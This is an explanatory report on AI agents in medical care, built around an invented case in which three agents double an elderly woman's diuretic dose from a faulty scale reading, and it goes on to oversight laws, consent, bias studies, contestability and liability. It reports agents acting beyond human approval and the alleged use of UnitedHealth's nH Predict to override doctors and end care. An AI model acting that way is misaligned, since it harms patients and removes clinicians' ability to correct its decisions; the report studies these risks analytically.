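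Arizona addressed the quality of the review more directly. A 2025 law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law rules out signing denials in batches, but it is harder to enforce against a doctor who opens each file and almost always agrees with the software.

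Federal rules for Medicare Advantage plans, such as the woman's, also require a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise to review a denial based on medical necessity. In 2024 CMS told these plans that an algorithm may assist with a decision, but the decision must reflect the individual patient's circumstances. A prediction of recovery time based on other patients' data cannot by itself justify ending someone's care.

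In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot of AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, the part the government runs directly. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers selected services, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to assess requests, but a licensed clinician has to make any recommendation not to pay.

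CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they avert, so they have a financial reason to recommend refusals. CMS also adjusts the payments for performance on quality measures, which may weaken that incentive. Still, a clinician's review is less independent when the clinician's employer earns more from a refusal. Mello and colleagues had the same concern about reviewers at private insurers.

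All these laws protect patients from automated denials of payment. They do not require anyone to review an approval, and none was written for an agent that gives a patient too much of a drug. The woman's dose change falls under the older requirement that a licensed professional provide medical care. James Hennessy, a lawyer quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive, says physicians remain accountable to state licensing boards when AI is involved, but there is not yet enough case law to show how courts will treat such cases. In Europe, the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

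### The American Medical Association's framework

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, its main principle is that such an agent must be supported by evidence and must keep performing well. Its four questions cover what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for it.

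The framework ties an agent's authority to a specific function, which suits the woman's case. Evidence that vendor B's agent summarises records accurately would not qualify it to change doses. Even if it had been shown to change doses safely in a hospital, where nurses weigh the patients, it might not qualify to do so from readings taken at home.

The framework is non-binding guidance. At the end of the month, the AMA released a second document, on how different parties should share responsibility for clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA has also adopted a policy that physicians with appropriate expertise should review insurers' coverage decisions, according to the urgent care journal JUCM. Such rules preserve physicians' authority and work, so physicians have a professional interest in them. But in the AMA's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians reported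 using AI professionally.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing the effect of reducing human review as evidence accumulates. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for such experiments. A 2026 AMA resolution mentions the pilot alongside the Healthy Technology Act, a bill in Congress that could let AI prescribe drugs nationally.

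At launch, the pilot covered about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. A patient paid $4 and answered questions from the system, which passed uncertain cases to a physician. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they took effect. After that, the AI could renew drugs in that class without prior approval.

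The threshold of 250 is easy to understand but provides limited evidence about rare errors. Suppose the physicians found no serious error in 250 renewals. If the true error rate were 1.2%, a clean run of that length would still occur about one time in 20:

0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

So even a perfect result could not rule out a serious error rate of about 1.2%, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. The calculation also assumes the physicians would notice every error. If they tended to agree with the AI, the AI could pass the threshold more easily than it should.

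Doctronic's main evidence at the launch was that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is encouraging, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an existing prescription is still suitable. Agreement with physicians also does not show that the patients did well.

The AMA's John Whyte responded that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Supporters of the pilot see a risk in the existing system too, because people who can't renew a prescription in time may run out of medicine. Both dangers are real, and comparing them would require figures on missed doses and hospital visits as well as on the AI's errors.

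Renewals are relatively safe to automate because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the dose, but that choice may have been wrong. If the woman's prescription for 80 mg came up for renewal before anyone discovered the fault in the scale, a system that treated the existing dose as correct would extend the error. To avoid this, it would need to check whether the dose had changed recently, who had approved the change and how she had felt since.

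### Delay and formality

Opponents of compulsory review argue that it can harm patients without protecting them. A patient who is retaining fluid may get worse while a request waits for a nurse. If the queue grows, reviewers speed up and eventually approve almost everything. The organisation then has the delay and cost of review but little of the benefit, and nurses have signed off on decisions they barely looked at.

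Trained physicians followed bad advice even when they had more than 12 minutes per case, and Cigna's doctors reportedly spent about a second on each. A law can require reviewers to sign off without ensuring they have time to think. Review can also make care worse if clinicians withhold treatment when the AI is uncertain, as they did in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

But these arguments mainly count against reviewing too many actions with too little information. The cardiologists who checked AMIE's work and the pathologists who read lung tissue with AI help did much better, and both groups could consult the original evidence. Spending three hours a day on 20 dose changes, with a telephone call for each, is a different kind of review from spending 5,000 hours a year clicking through everything.

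A clinic can also measure whether its review has become a formality. It could test the nurses with planted errors, as it would test a supervisory agent, while making sure that none reaches a patient. It could also record how long each review takes and how often a nurse calls the patient. A low refusal rate is weak evidence of this by itself, because a good agent would give nurses few reasons to refuse. If the nurses approve most of the planted errors, the clinic should give them fewer cases and better evidence before relying on their approval.

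## What changes when the patient cannot check or object?

Patients catch some errors that professionals and software miss, because they see the tablets and feel the effects. Age, illness or circumstances can leave a patient unable to do this. Someone else then has to notice problems, ask questions and object on the patient's behalf, and needs the authority to do so.

### The patient as a safeguard

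A patient who takes one white tablet every morning will probably notice if the new label lists two. She can ask the pharmacist why, so that a person looks at the record. If her insurer refuses to pay for a scan, she can appeal. None of this takes medical training. When Abbott's glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, users' reports helped reveal the fault.

| Situation | Noticing a change | Asking why | Appealing |
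|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | May not remember the old dose | May forget the answer | Struggles with forms and deadlines |
| Childhood | Does not know what the medicine should be | Relies on a parent | Relies on a parent |
| Mental health crisis | May be too distressed or sedated to check | Staff may take a complaint for a symptom | May recover only after the deadline |
| Disability | A blind patient may not be able to read the label | A deaf patient may not be able to use the phone line | The form may not work with a screen reader |
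| Limited command of the local language | Sees a new tablet but cannot read the leaflet | Needs an interpreter | Needs a translation of the denial letter |
| Isolation | Nobody else sees the tablets | Nobody suggests a call | Nobody helps with the paperwork |

Vulnerabilities do the most damage when they combine. A man with dementia may have a wife who counts his tablets, and a woman who lives alone may have an excellent memory. The woman in the invented example has early dementia and lives alone, so she has neither protection.

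How easily a patient can check or object also depends on the kind of decision. An insurer's denial comes with a letter that gives a reason and explains how to appeal, whereas a new dose may come with only a new label.

### What appeals reveal about errors

The best count of patients' objections comes from Medicare Advantage, the woman's type of insurance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

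Appeal results do not show that about four in five of all denials are wrong, because people do not choose at random which denials to appeal. A doctor's office is more likely to appeal if the case looks strong, so the denials that go unappealed may be better justified on average. But many people fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. Mello and colleagues mention that patients find the denial letters hard to understand. A reversal also does not prove that the insurer misjudged what it first received, because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document.

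Out of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115 and insurers reversed about 93. Based on the published figures, the share of denials that deserved reversal could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 unappealed denials would have survived an appeal, to 97.8%, if none would have. If 20% of the unappealed denials would have been reversed on appeal, that would be more than 700,000 requests in a year.

Reversal rates also vary too much for one group's rate to be applied to another. They ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. The rate in traditional Medicare, which requires authorisation for far fewer services, was 28.7% in 2022.

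A better estimate would require independent reviewers to reassess a random sample of the denials that were not appealed. Insurers only have to submit totals for each Medicare contract, so the data cannot show whether people with dementia appeal less often than others. Medicare's administrators are testing more detailed reporting by plan and service, which KFF expects will help show whether some members face more denials. It would still not show which members were able to appeal.

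Complaints about agents are just as hard to interpret. If a monitoring company receives few complaints about dose changes, its agents may be accurate, or its patients may be unable to complain.

### Consent to an exchange the patient cannot see

Informed consent means that a patient agrees to treatment after someone has explained what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. The woman agreed to let the monitoring company collect her weight readings and share them with the clinic, which did not give three agents consent to change her dose.

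Xie and colleagues list threats to informed consent among the main ethical problems of multi-agent care, because patients and clinicians may not understand how much the agents decide. The remedies they collect from other researchers include telling patients that AI is involved, giving them a summary they can understand, stating in the consent process what the AI may do alone, and having a clinician explain the AI's recommendations. Mello and colleagues report that only half of insurers have a process for deciding when to tell patients about their use of AI.

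Patients do not approve every piece of software in a hospital, and most would learn nothing from a list of vendors and protocols. But one fact concerns the woman directly, and a nurse could explain it in one sentence: "Your water tablet may go up or down without a nurse or doctor looking at it first." She might well refuse. If the clinic required a nurse's approval when she enrolled and dropped the requirement a year later, she would have consented to a different arrangement from the one now in use.

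A patient with dementia may understand an explanation on Monday and forget it by Thursday. Her consent may still be valid, but she can no longer use what she learned to spot a mistake, and a better consent form cannot solve that problem.

### Capacity and the daughter's authority

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Clinicians generally ask whether the person can understand the relevant information, see that it applies to them, weigh the options and communicate a choice. A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself mean that a person lacks capacity. The woman might be able to decide about a tablet in the morning but not about an operation in the evening, when she is tired.

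An agent that read "dementia" in the record and sent every question to the daughter would take decisions away from a woman who can still make them. If it instead phoned the woman and accepted a polite "yes" to a higher dose, it might record consent she never meaningfully gave.

A proxy is a person with legal authority to make health decisions for someone who lacks capacity. The patient can appoint one in advance, usually through a health care power of attorney, or a court can appoint a guardian. Many American states also let a close relative decide if nobody has been appointed. Parents normally decide for young children. A proxy is supposed to follow the patient's known wishes or, if nobody knows them, the patient's best interests.

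This authority typically starts only when the patient loses capacity. The daughter "helps" her mother with decisions, which may give her no legal power. While her mother has capacity, the daughter can advise but not overrule her.

### Passing a proxy's authority to an agent

American law often calls a human proxy an "agent", but statutes generally require that agent to be an individual person. Under a long-standing principle of agency law, someone given authority to make judgements for another person also cannot delegate those judgements without that person's permission. The daughter therefore probably cannot appoint an AI agent to decide in her place, although the details depend on where she lives.

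The daughter can still use an agent as a tool. It could collect her mother's weights, translate a letter or fill in an appeal for her to read and sign. It could also ask for a second weighing whenever a reading looked odd. But if it accepted a higher dose because the daughter would probably have agreed, it would be making a judgement that the law gave to her.

The clinic would also have trouble verifying the arrangement. A signed chain of permissions could prove that the daughter had authorised the agent, but not that she had authority over her mother's care, because that authority depends on a legal document and on a clinician's assessment of her mother's capacity that week.

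Suppose the woman set up a personal assistant before her illness and told it she wanted to stay out of hospital almost no matter what. The assistant accepts the higher dose on her behalf. Her daughter, who saw her dizzy on Sunday, objects.

The assistant has no authority to decide. If the woman has capacity, the clinic should ask her. If she lacks it and her daughter is her proxy, the daughter decides, and she should take into account the assistant's record of what her mother wanted. If nobody holds formal authority, the clinician has to follow the local rules on who decides. Until the decision is made, it is usually safest to keep the last dose a clinician approved, unless waiting is dangerous. A system that acted on the first reply would nearly always follow the assistant's answer, since software answers in seconds and the daughter may be at work.

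### Identical patients with different descriptions

A patient who cannot object depends more on fair treatment from the start. Researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution.

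The models' recommendations changed with the patient's label, even though the clinical facts stayed the same. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results, the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Some labels led to more care, but an unnecessary invasive procedure is also a harm.

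Results from newer tests are mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on pain cases, varying only the patient's race and sex. Across 58,080 responses, no difference between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Every difference in rated pain was too small to matter clinically. The results for opioids were less precise, and a smaller part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

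The choice of model made far more difference. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. When the researchers ran one model through a different provider, at a different numerical precision, the rate rose by about 25 percentage points. A clinic that had tested its agent for fairness would have to test it again after such a change.

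Race and sex may also be the descriptions that developers have worked hardest on. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency triage by Jarrett and colleagues in which psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use and age caused harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Several of the descriptions that caused harmful changes apply to people who would have trouble objecting.

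Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, used 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. They asked each model for an urgency level, added one line of background and asked again. They had told the models to ignore such details, but the added line still changed the answer in 5% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. The most stable model was a small one that the researchers had trained on triage, and the least stable was a much larger medical model from Google.

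Those percentages overstate unfairness, because arrival by ambulance can be a real sign of urgency and some models react to almost any added text. Before its extra training, the small model changed its answer in 19% of cases with an added line that the patient spoke English, and in 26% with a line that the patient needed an interpreter. The interpreter line raised the urgency more often than it lowered it. A line about limited ability to describe symptoms also lowered the urgency less often (5%) than a line about clear understanding (18%). So the evidence does not show that models consistently give vulnerable people lower priority.

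No single patient can see this kind of unequal treatment. The woman cannot compare her dose with that of an otherwise identical patient whose record does not mention dementia. Even a patient in full health could not contest it on her own, and detecting it requires a test across many cases.

### Contestability and explanation

Nguyen, Fournier and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Multi-Agent Algorithmic Care Systems Demand Contestability for Trustworthy AI*, that when several agents decide together, people must be able to contest the decision as well as have it explained. An explanation may help people understand an output, but it gives them no means of correcting it. A contestable system has to be transparent, offer structured opportunities to intervene, and provide ways to review, correct or override its decisions. Their framework keeps people involved and combines two methods.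 Structured argumentation sets out the reasons for and against a decision, so that people can challenge a specific one. Role-based contestation ties the challenge to a person's role in the patient's care.

In the woman's case, an accurate explanation would say that her weight rose by 2.5 kg in a week and that this met the threshold. Anyone who read it would find it sensible. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show more formally that standard explanation methods can reveal that a model errs somewhere among similar cases, but not that this particular decision is wrong. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. Their examples are loans and accusations of cheating in exams, but the categories fit the dose change well:

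- Incorrect data: the weight came from a faulty scale.
- Evidence that the system neglected: the woman has no swelling and feels dizzy when she stands up.
- Conflicting models: other models with equally good support would have left the dose alone.

The evidence about the scale and the dizziness is in her home, and someone has to go there or telephone to get it.

A nurse's approval does not automatically make a decision easier to contest. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when a person makes a decision based on a model's advice, the patient also needs to understand how that person used the advice. The daughter would have to find out whether the nurse had telephoned or only compared two numbers.

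*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy. The woman's case fails the first part of this test because she does not know that a decision has been made. A "challenge this" button in an app would mostly help patients who are already well placed to protect themselves. Nguyen, Fournier and colleagues describe "care partners" who challenge the system for the patient, but this helps only patients who have one.

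Research outside medicine suggests how much that role involves. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) draws on interviews with people seeking land deeds near Chennai in India and affordable housing around Boston in the United States. Algorithms did not make the decisions in either place. To contest a refusal, people needed clear information, but they also needed help from charity workers, lawyers and case managers. The study calls this help "accompaniment", a term from the physician Paul Farmer, and stresses that the helper stays until the person being helped considers the matter finished.

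### An advocate, a notice or a stricter default

When a patient cannot check a dose change, the easiest substitute is to message the proxy or another trusted person before the dose changes. For example, a patient's daughter might receive this message: "Your mother's scale shows a gain of 2.5 kg. The clinic proposes to double her water tablet. Does she have swollen ankles, and can you weigh her on another scale?" Her answers could give the agents evidence they lack.

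Such a message only works if it reaches the daughter and she understands it, and the sensor recall in New Zealand showed that neither is certain. Her silence should therefore not count as agreement. While her mother has capacity, the clinic would also need the mother's permission to share the information. Some relatives neglect or exploit the person they are supposed to protect, so a notice to the family cannot be the only safeguard.

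A patient with no suitable relative needs an advocate who is independent of the insurer, the clinic and any vendor. England and Wales provide one for some people who lack capacity and have nobody close to consult, mainly for serious medical treatment and moves into care. A change of diuretic dose would normally be too minor to qualify. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026), which studied tools for social counsellors, found that human intervention remains crucial when people contest AI decisions, and that explanations can help the counsellor find grounds for a challenge.

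Advocacy need not take much time if advocates handle only the cases that need them. Suppose a clinic's agents propose 20 dose changes a day, and two of those are for patients who cannot check the change and have no one else to check it for them. If each of those two cases took 30 minutes, the clinic would need an advocate for an hour a day.

The clinic could also adopt a stricter default, under which no agent may raise such a patient's dose until a person has confirmed the facts with someone who has seen her. This protects patients who have no proxy, and it does not depend on anyone complaining. But it could make people with dementia wait longer for treatment than others, so it needs a time limit, like any other review.

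The label that triggers the stricter rule might also change the prescribing agent's recommendation. The triage studies suggest this could happen if the clinic writes "vulnerable, psychiatric history" into the text the agent reads. To avoid this, an ordinary program could use the label to require a telephone call without passing it to the agent. But the agent would still need some details. Dementia, for example, affects whether a patient can manage a complicated schedule of tablets.

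### The case that agents would help

Many vulnerable people already have little protection. Before the woman had a connected scale, nobody checked her weight between appointments, and many patients have no cardiologist nearby. A fair comparison is between the agents and the care she would otherwise get, which may be none.

The appeal figures also support this argument. If the tools that draft appeals for hospitals led to appeals against another 10% of the 2024 denials, and insurers reversed only half of those denials, about 205,000 more requests would succeed. Mello and colleagues also expect AI to help insurers explain their denials more clearly. People who now give up at the first form could gain the most.

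A tool that chooses cases by predicting success from an insurer's past behaviour may give up on treatments that the insurer has always refused. Mello and colleagues warn that this rewards insurers for continuing to refuse them. A hospital could use the time the software saves to help patients who are refused these treatments, but it might equally cut staff.

Agents could object as well as ask questions. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) allows for automated systems, as well as people, to contest another system's decision. An agent working for the woman could ask vendor A's agent whether a second scale had confirmed the weight. To do more than ask, it would need its own information, for example from a morning phone call to ask her how she felt.

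The risks differ between these uses. A mistaken appeal mostly wastes an insurer's time, and an unnecessary question about a scale takes a few minutes, but a mistaken dose harms a patient who may not be able to tell anyone. An agent that phoned the woman every morning in her own language, and called her daughter when something seemed wrong, could make her safer even if it could not change her dose.

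## Who is answerable when an agent acted on another's instruction?

The people and companies behind the agents are answerable, because an AI agent cannot own money, lose a licence or appear in court. Which of them must pay depends on what the injured patient can prove. In the European Union, a new law makes it easier to claim against the makers of software marketed from 9 December 2026. American patients mostly rely on older rules about careless treatment and defective products. No court appears to have ruled yet on harm caused by one AI agent's instruction to another, so lawyers would have to argue the invented woman's case from general rules.

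### What the woman would have to prove

To win a negligence claim, the woman must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable person or company would have been, and that this carelessness caused her injury.

In a product liability claim, the injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. In many American states, proving that a design is defective requires showing that a safer, practical design was available. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

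An employer answers for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. An agent is not an employee, so the woman would need to show either that a person made a mistake or that the institution itself was careless in how it chose, set up or supervised the agent.

| Party | Negligence | Product liability | Employer's or institution's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale's maker | It tested the scale poorly or ignored complaints | The scale was faulty | An employee's careless work in production |
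| Vendor A | It should have foreseen false weights | The monitoring agent requests doses without a second weighing | An employee's careless design or testing |
| Monitoring company | It let the agent request doses on unconfirmed weights | Usually none, unless it sells the agent under its own name | Poor supervision of the agent |
| Vendor B | It should have built in checks of symptoms and kidney function | The prescribing agent lacks those checks | An employee's careless design or testing |
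| Clinic | It removed human approval without an adequate substitute | Usually none, because it provides care | A staff member's mistake, or an unsafe system of care |
| Supervising cardiologist | She set too wide a dose range or failed to follow up | None | The clinic answers for her mistake if it employs her |
| Vendor C | It should have made the agent flag a doubled dose at age 82 | The pharmacy agent lacks that warning | An employee's careless design or testing |
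| Pharmacy | It should have questioned the prescription | None, because the tablets were sound | A pharmacist's mistake, or an unsafe dispensing system |

The claim against the scale's maker is the simplest, provided that the daughter doesn't throw the scale away before an expert can test it. The maker might argue that it sold the scale for fitness, not medical dosing, or that someone had dropped it.

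The clinic is the most natural target for a negligence claim because it held the woman's record, had the authority to prescribe and chose to allow dose changes without approval. The pharmacy is in a much stronger position, since it received a genuine prescription for an ordinary dose. The claim against the cardiologist depends on what she knew. If she had approved a range of 40 to 80 mg because the clinic told her a nurse would check each change, the clinic would be mainly at fault.

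### When every agent did its job

The woman can easily show that each agent contributed to her fall, since she would not have taken the extra tablets if any of the three had refused. To establish liability, she must also connect the injury to something a defendant did wrong, but vendors A, B and C can each produce a specification that its agent followed exactly.

One reply is that the specification was the mistake. A monitoring agent designed to request a higher dose based on one scale's reading will do so even when the scale is wrong. The woman's lawyer would therefore argue that the design was at fault, and could point out that requesting a second weighing takes almost no effort.

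Even then, she has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented her fall. Suppose the clinic should have had a nurse approve each change. A nurse who only compared the request with the record would probably have approved it too, so the clinic could argue that its failure made no difference.

Suppose such a nurse would catch 20% of false weights, and a nurse who telephoned the patient would catch 80%. Civil courts in the United States generally require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true. The woman would therefore lose if she proved only that the clinic should have required approval, but she would have a good case if she proved that reasonable approval included a telephone call.

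An 82-year-old with heart failure might fall for many reasons, and the woman may not remember whether she felt dizzy that morning. Her lawyer would need blood tests from the day of the fall, the old and new prescriptions, and the agents' logs.

American courts have sometimes helped patients who could not know what happened to them. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court let him sue everyone who had cared for him while he was unconscious, and left it to them to explain the injury. A court might not extend that rule to the woman's case. The man's injury was of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, whereas falls are common in old age, and her three agents belong to separate companies.

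### The EU's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for death, personal injury and some damage to property and data. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If the woman lived in the EU, she could claim against the vendors as well as the scale's maker. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is also liable for injuries, though not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the woman can claim against its importer.

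Because the directive excludes information from the definition of a product, the defective product is the scale that produced the false weight reading, not the reading itself.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it and the needs of the people it is meant for. It is foreseeable that a home scale will sometimes fail, and that some heart failure patients will have dementia and not notice a wrong dose. Vendor B therefore could not simply reply that its agent would have chosen the right dose if the weight had been correct.

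A manufacturer can be liable for services connected to its product. One of the directive's examples is a health monitoring service that relies on a product's sensors. If the scale's maker provides such a service, or consents to another company connecting one, the service can count as a component of the scale. The maker would then be liable for defects in the service as well as in the scale.

Making a connection technically possible is not enough to count as consent. A scale maker that only publishes an interface would not be answerable for vendor A's agent. By the same reasoning, vendor B is probably not answerable for vendor A's agent just because its own agent accepts A2A messages. Vendor B still has to make its own agent reasonably safe against bad requests.

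Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including an update or the lack of a necessary one. So vendor B would remain liable if it replaced the agent's model and the new model prescribed less cautiously. A clinic that substantially altered the agent without the vendor's agreement could become liable as a manufacturer.

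### Evidence and presumptions

An injured patient rarely has the documents that would prove her case. Under the directive, once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

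- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the woman need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can still overturn any of these presumptions with evidence.

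If a court had already found one scale defective, it could treat others from the same production series as defective without testing them. That would help if someone had thrown away the woman's scale.

These rules have gaps. The duty to disclose falls on the defendants, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the woman sued only vendor B, she might not get the monitoring company's logs, which gives her a reason to sue several companies at once. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak against a claim about a false weight, but stronger against a claim about behaviour that emerged only when several new agents interacted.

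The directive also covers products, not care. The clinic would normally answer for its care under national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act does not give patients compensation, so it cannot fill this gap by itself.

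### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products marketed after 8 December, a date that lawmakers have corrected by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five that had made no known progress.

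Germany has since finished too. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a patient generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and a patient may be able to claim against the state for the delay. Even so, a patient in Austria could face a harder case than one in Germany over the same agent.

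Some differences between countries will remain even after every country has acted. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, and that compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that might make the presumptions for complex cases easier to obtain, and courts may have to reconcile that wording with the directive.

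Products already on the market stay under the old law. If the woman had bought her scale in 2025 and the clinic had bought a newly released agent in 2027, different laws would cover the two products. A software update that substantially changes an old agent can bring it under the new law.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and authorities can fine those that break it. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. Here vendor B is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. A clinic that adapts a general-purpose agent to make treatment decisions can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on heavier duties.

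Providers of high-risk systems must manage known and foreseeable risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning oversight to a nurse who had no power to refuse a dose change would not meet that standard.

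Deployers must also make sure input data is relevant and representative, but only so far as they control it. The clinic does not control the scale in the woman's bathroom, so this duty might not cover the most important input. The clinic's wider duty to monitor the agent would still apply.

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing the AI Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start then, but the omnibus amendments delayed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public health services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. An agent that sets drug doses would probably belong to the second group.

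The Act can still affect compensation indirectly. Once its duties apply, an agent without the required logging would break a mandatory safety rule, so a court could presume that it was defective. The EU's medical device rules already apply and can support the same presumption.

The Act requires logs to be kept for only six months, unless other laws require longer. Under the product liability directive, the woman would have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and who was responsible. If her daughter found out about the dose change after a year, the agents' logs might be gone. The organisations would need to keep message records for as long as a patient can bring a claim.

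### California's AB 316 and the FDA's line

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither Vendor B nor the clinic could defend itself by saying that Vendor B's agent had chosen the dose by itself.

AB 316 stops companies from blaming an AI, but it does not create a new right to compensation, and claimants must still prove their case. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and blame other parties. For example, Vendor B could say that the monitoring company should have confirmed the weight, and the monitoring company could say that the clinic should have checked the request.

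Federal law affects these claims because the FDA distinguishes medical devices from other software. An agent that issues a prescription without human review would have great difficulty qualifying for the decision-support exemption, which assumes that a professional reviews the recommendation. The FDA also treats software that analyses medical images or certain signals as a device, even if a doctor reviews the result.

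Device status can help or hurt an injured patient. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval under the FDA's most demanding procedure blocks many claims under state law. Most devices reach the market by easier routes, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the court let claims proceed over a device that had taken one of them. If software is not a device, its maker cannot use FDA approval as a defense, but the patient has no FDA review to use as evidence.

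A product's labeled intended use can shift the blame. Suppose vendor B sold its agent to draft prescriptions for a doctor's approval, and the clinic turned off the approval step. Vendor B would argue that the clinic had turned an advisory tool into something else. The clinic would ask why the product allowed this, and whether vendor B's sales staff had recommended it.

### The nH Predict case

In the best-known American lawsuit over AI and care, the families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued the insurer in Minnesota in November 2023. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. The families alleged that the company had used the tool to override doctors and cut off care too early.

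The complaint alleges a 90% error rate, based on how many denials were reversed on appeal. Like other appeal statistics, that figure is weak because the people who appeal are not a random sample. UnitedHealth says the tool guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced the state laws behind them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth had done anything wrong, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence.

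The case only partly applies to the woman's injury, because it concerns payment and a single company's tool. But it shows the value of a written promise about who decides. If her clinic's enrolment form had said that a nurse would review every dose change, she could rely on that statement without proving how three agents interacted.

### How contracts move the cost

The companies in the chain will usually have agreed who bears which losses. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's costs if someone sues it. A liability cap limits how much one company can recover from another.

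Suppose a court orders the clinic to pay the woman €400,000, and vendor B's contract caps its liability to the clinic at €50,000. The woman can still collect €400,000 from the clinic, because she never agreed to the cap. The clinic can recover only €50,000 from vendor B, even if the agent's design was mostly to blame. It has to bear the other €350,000 itself or claim it from its insurer.

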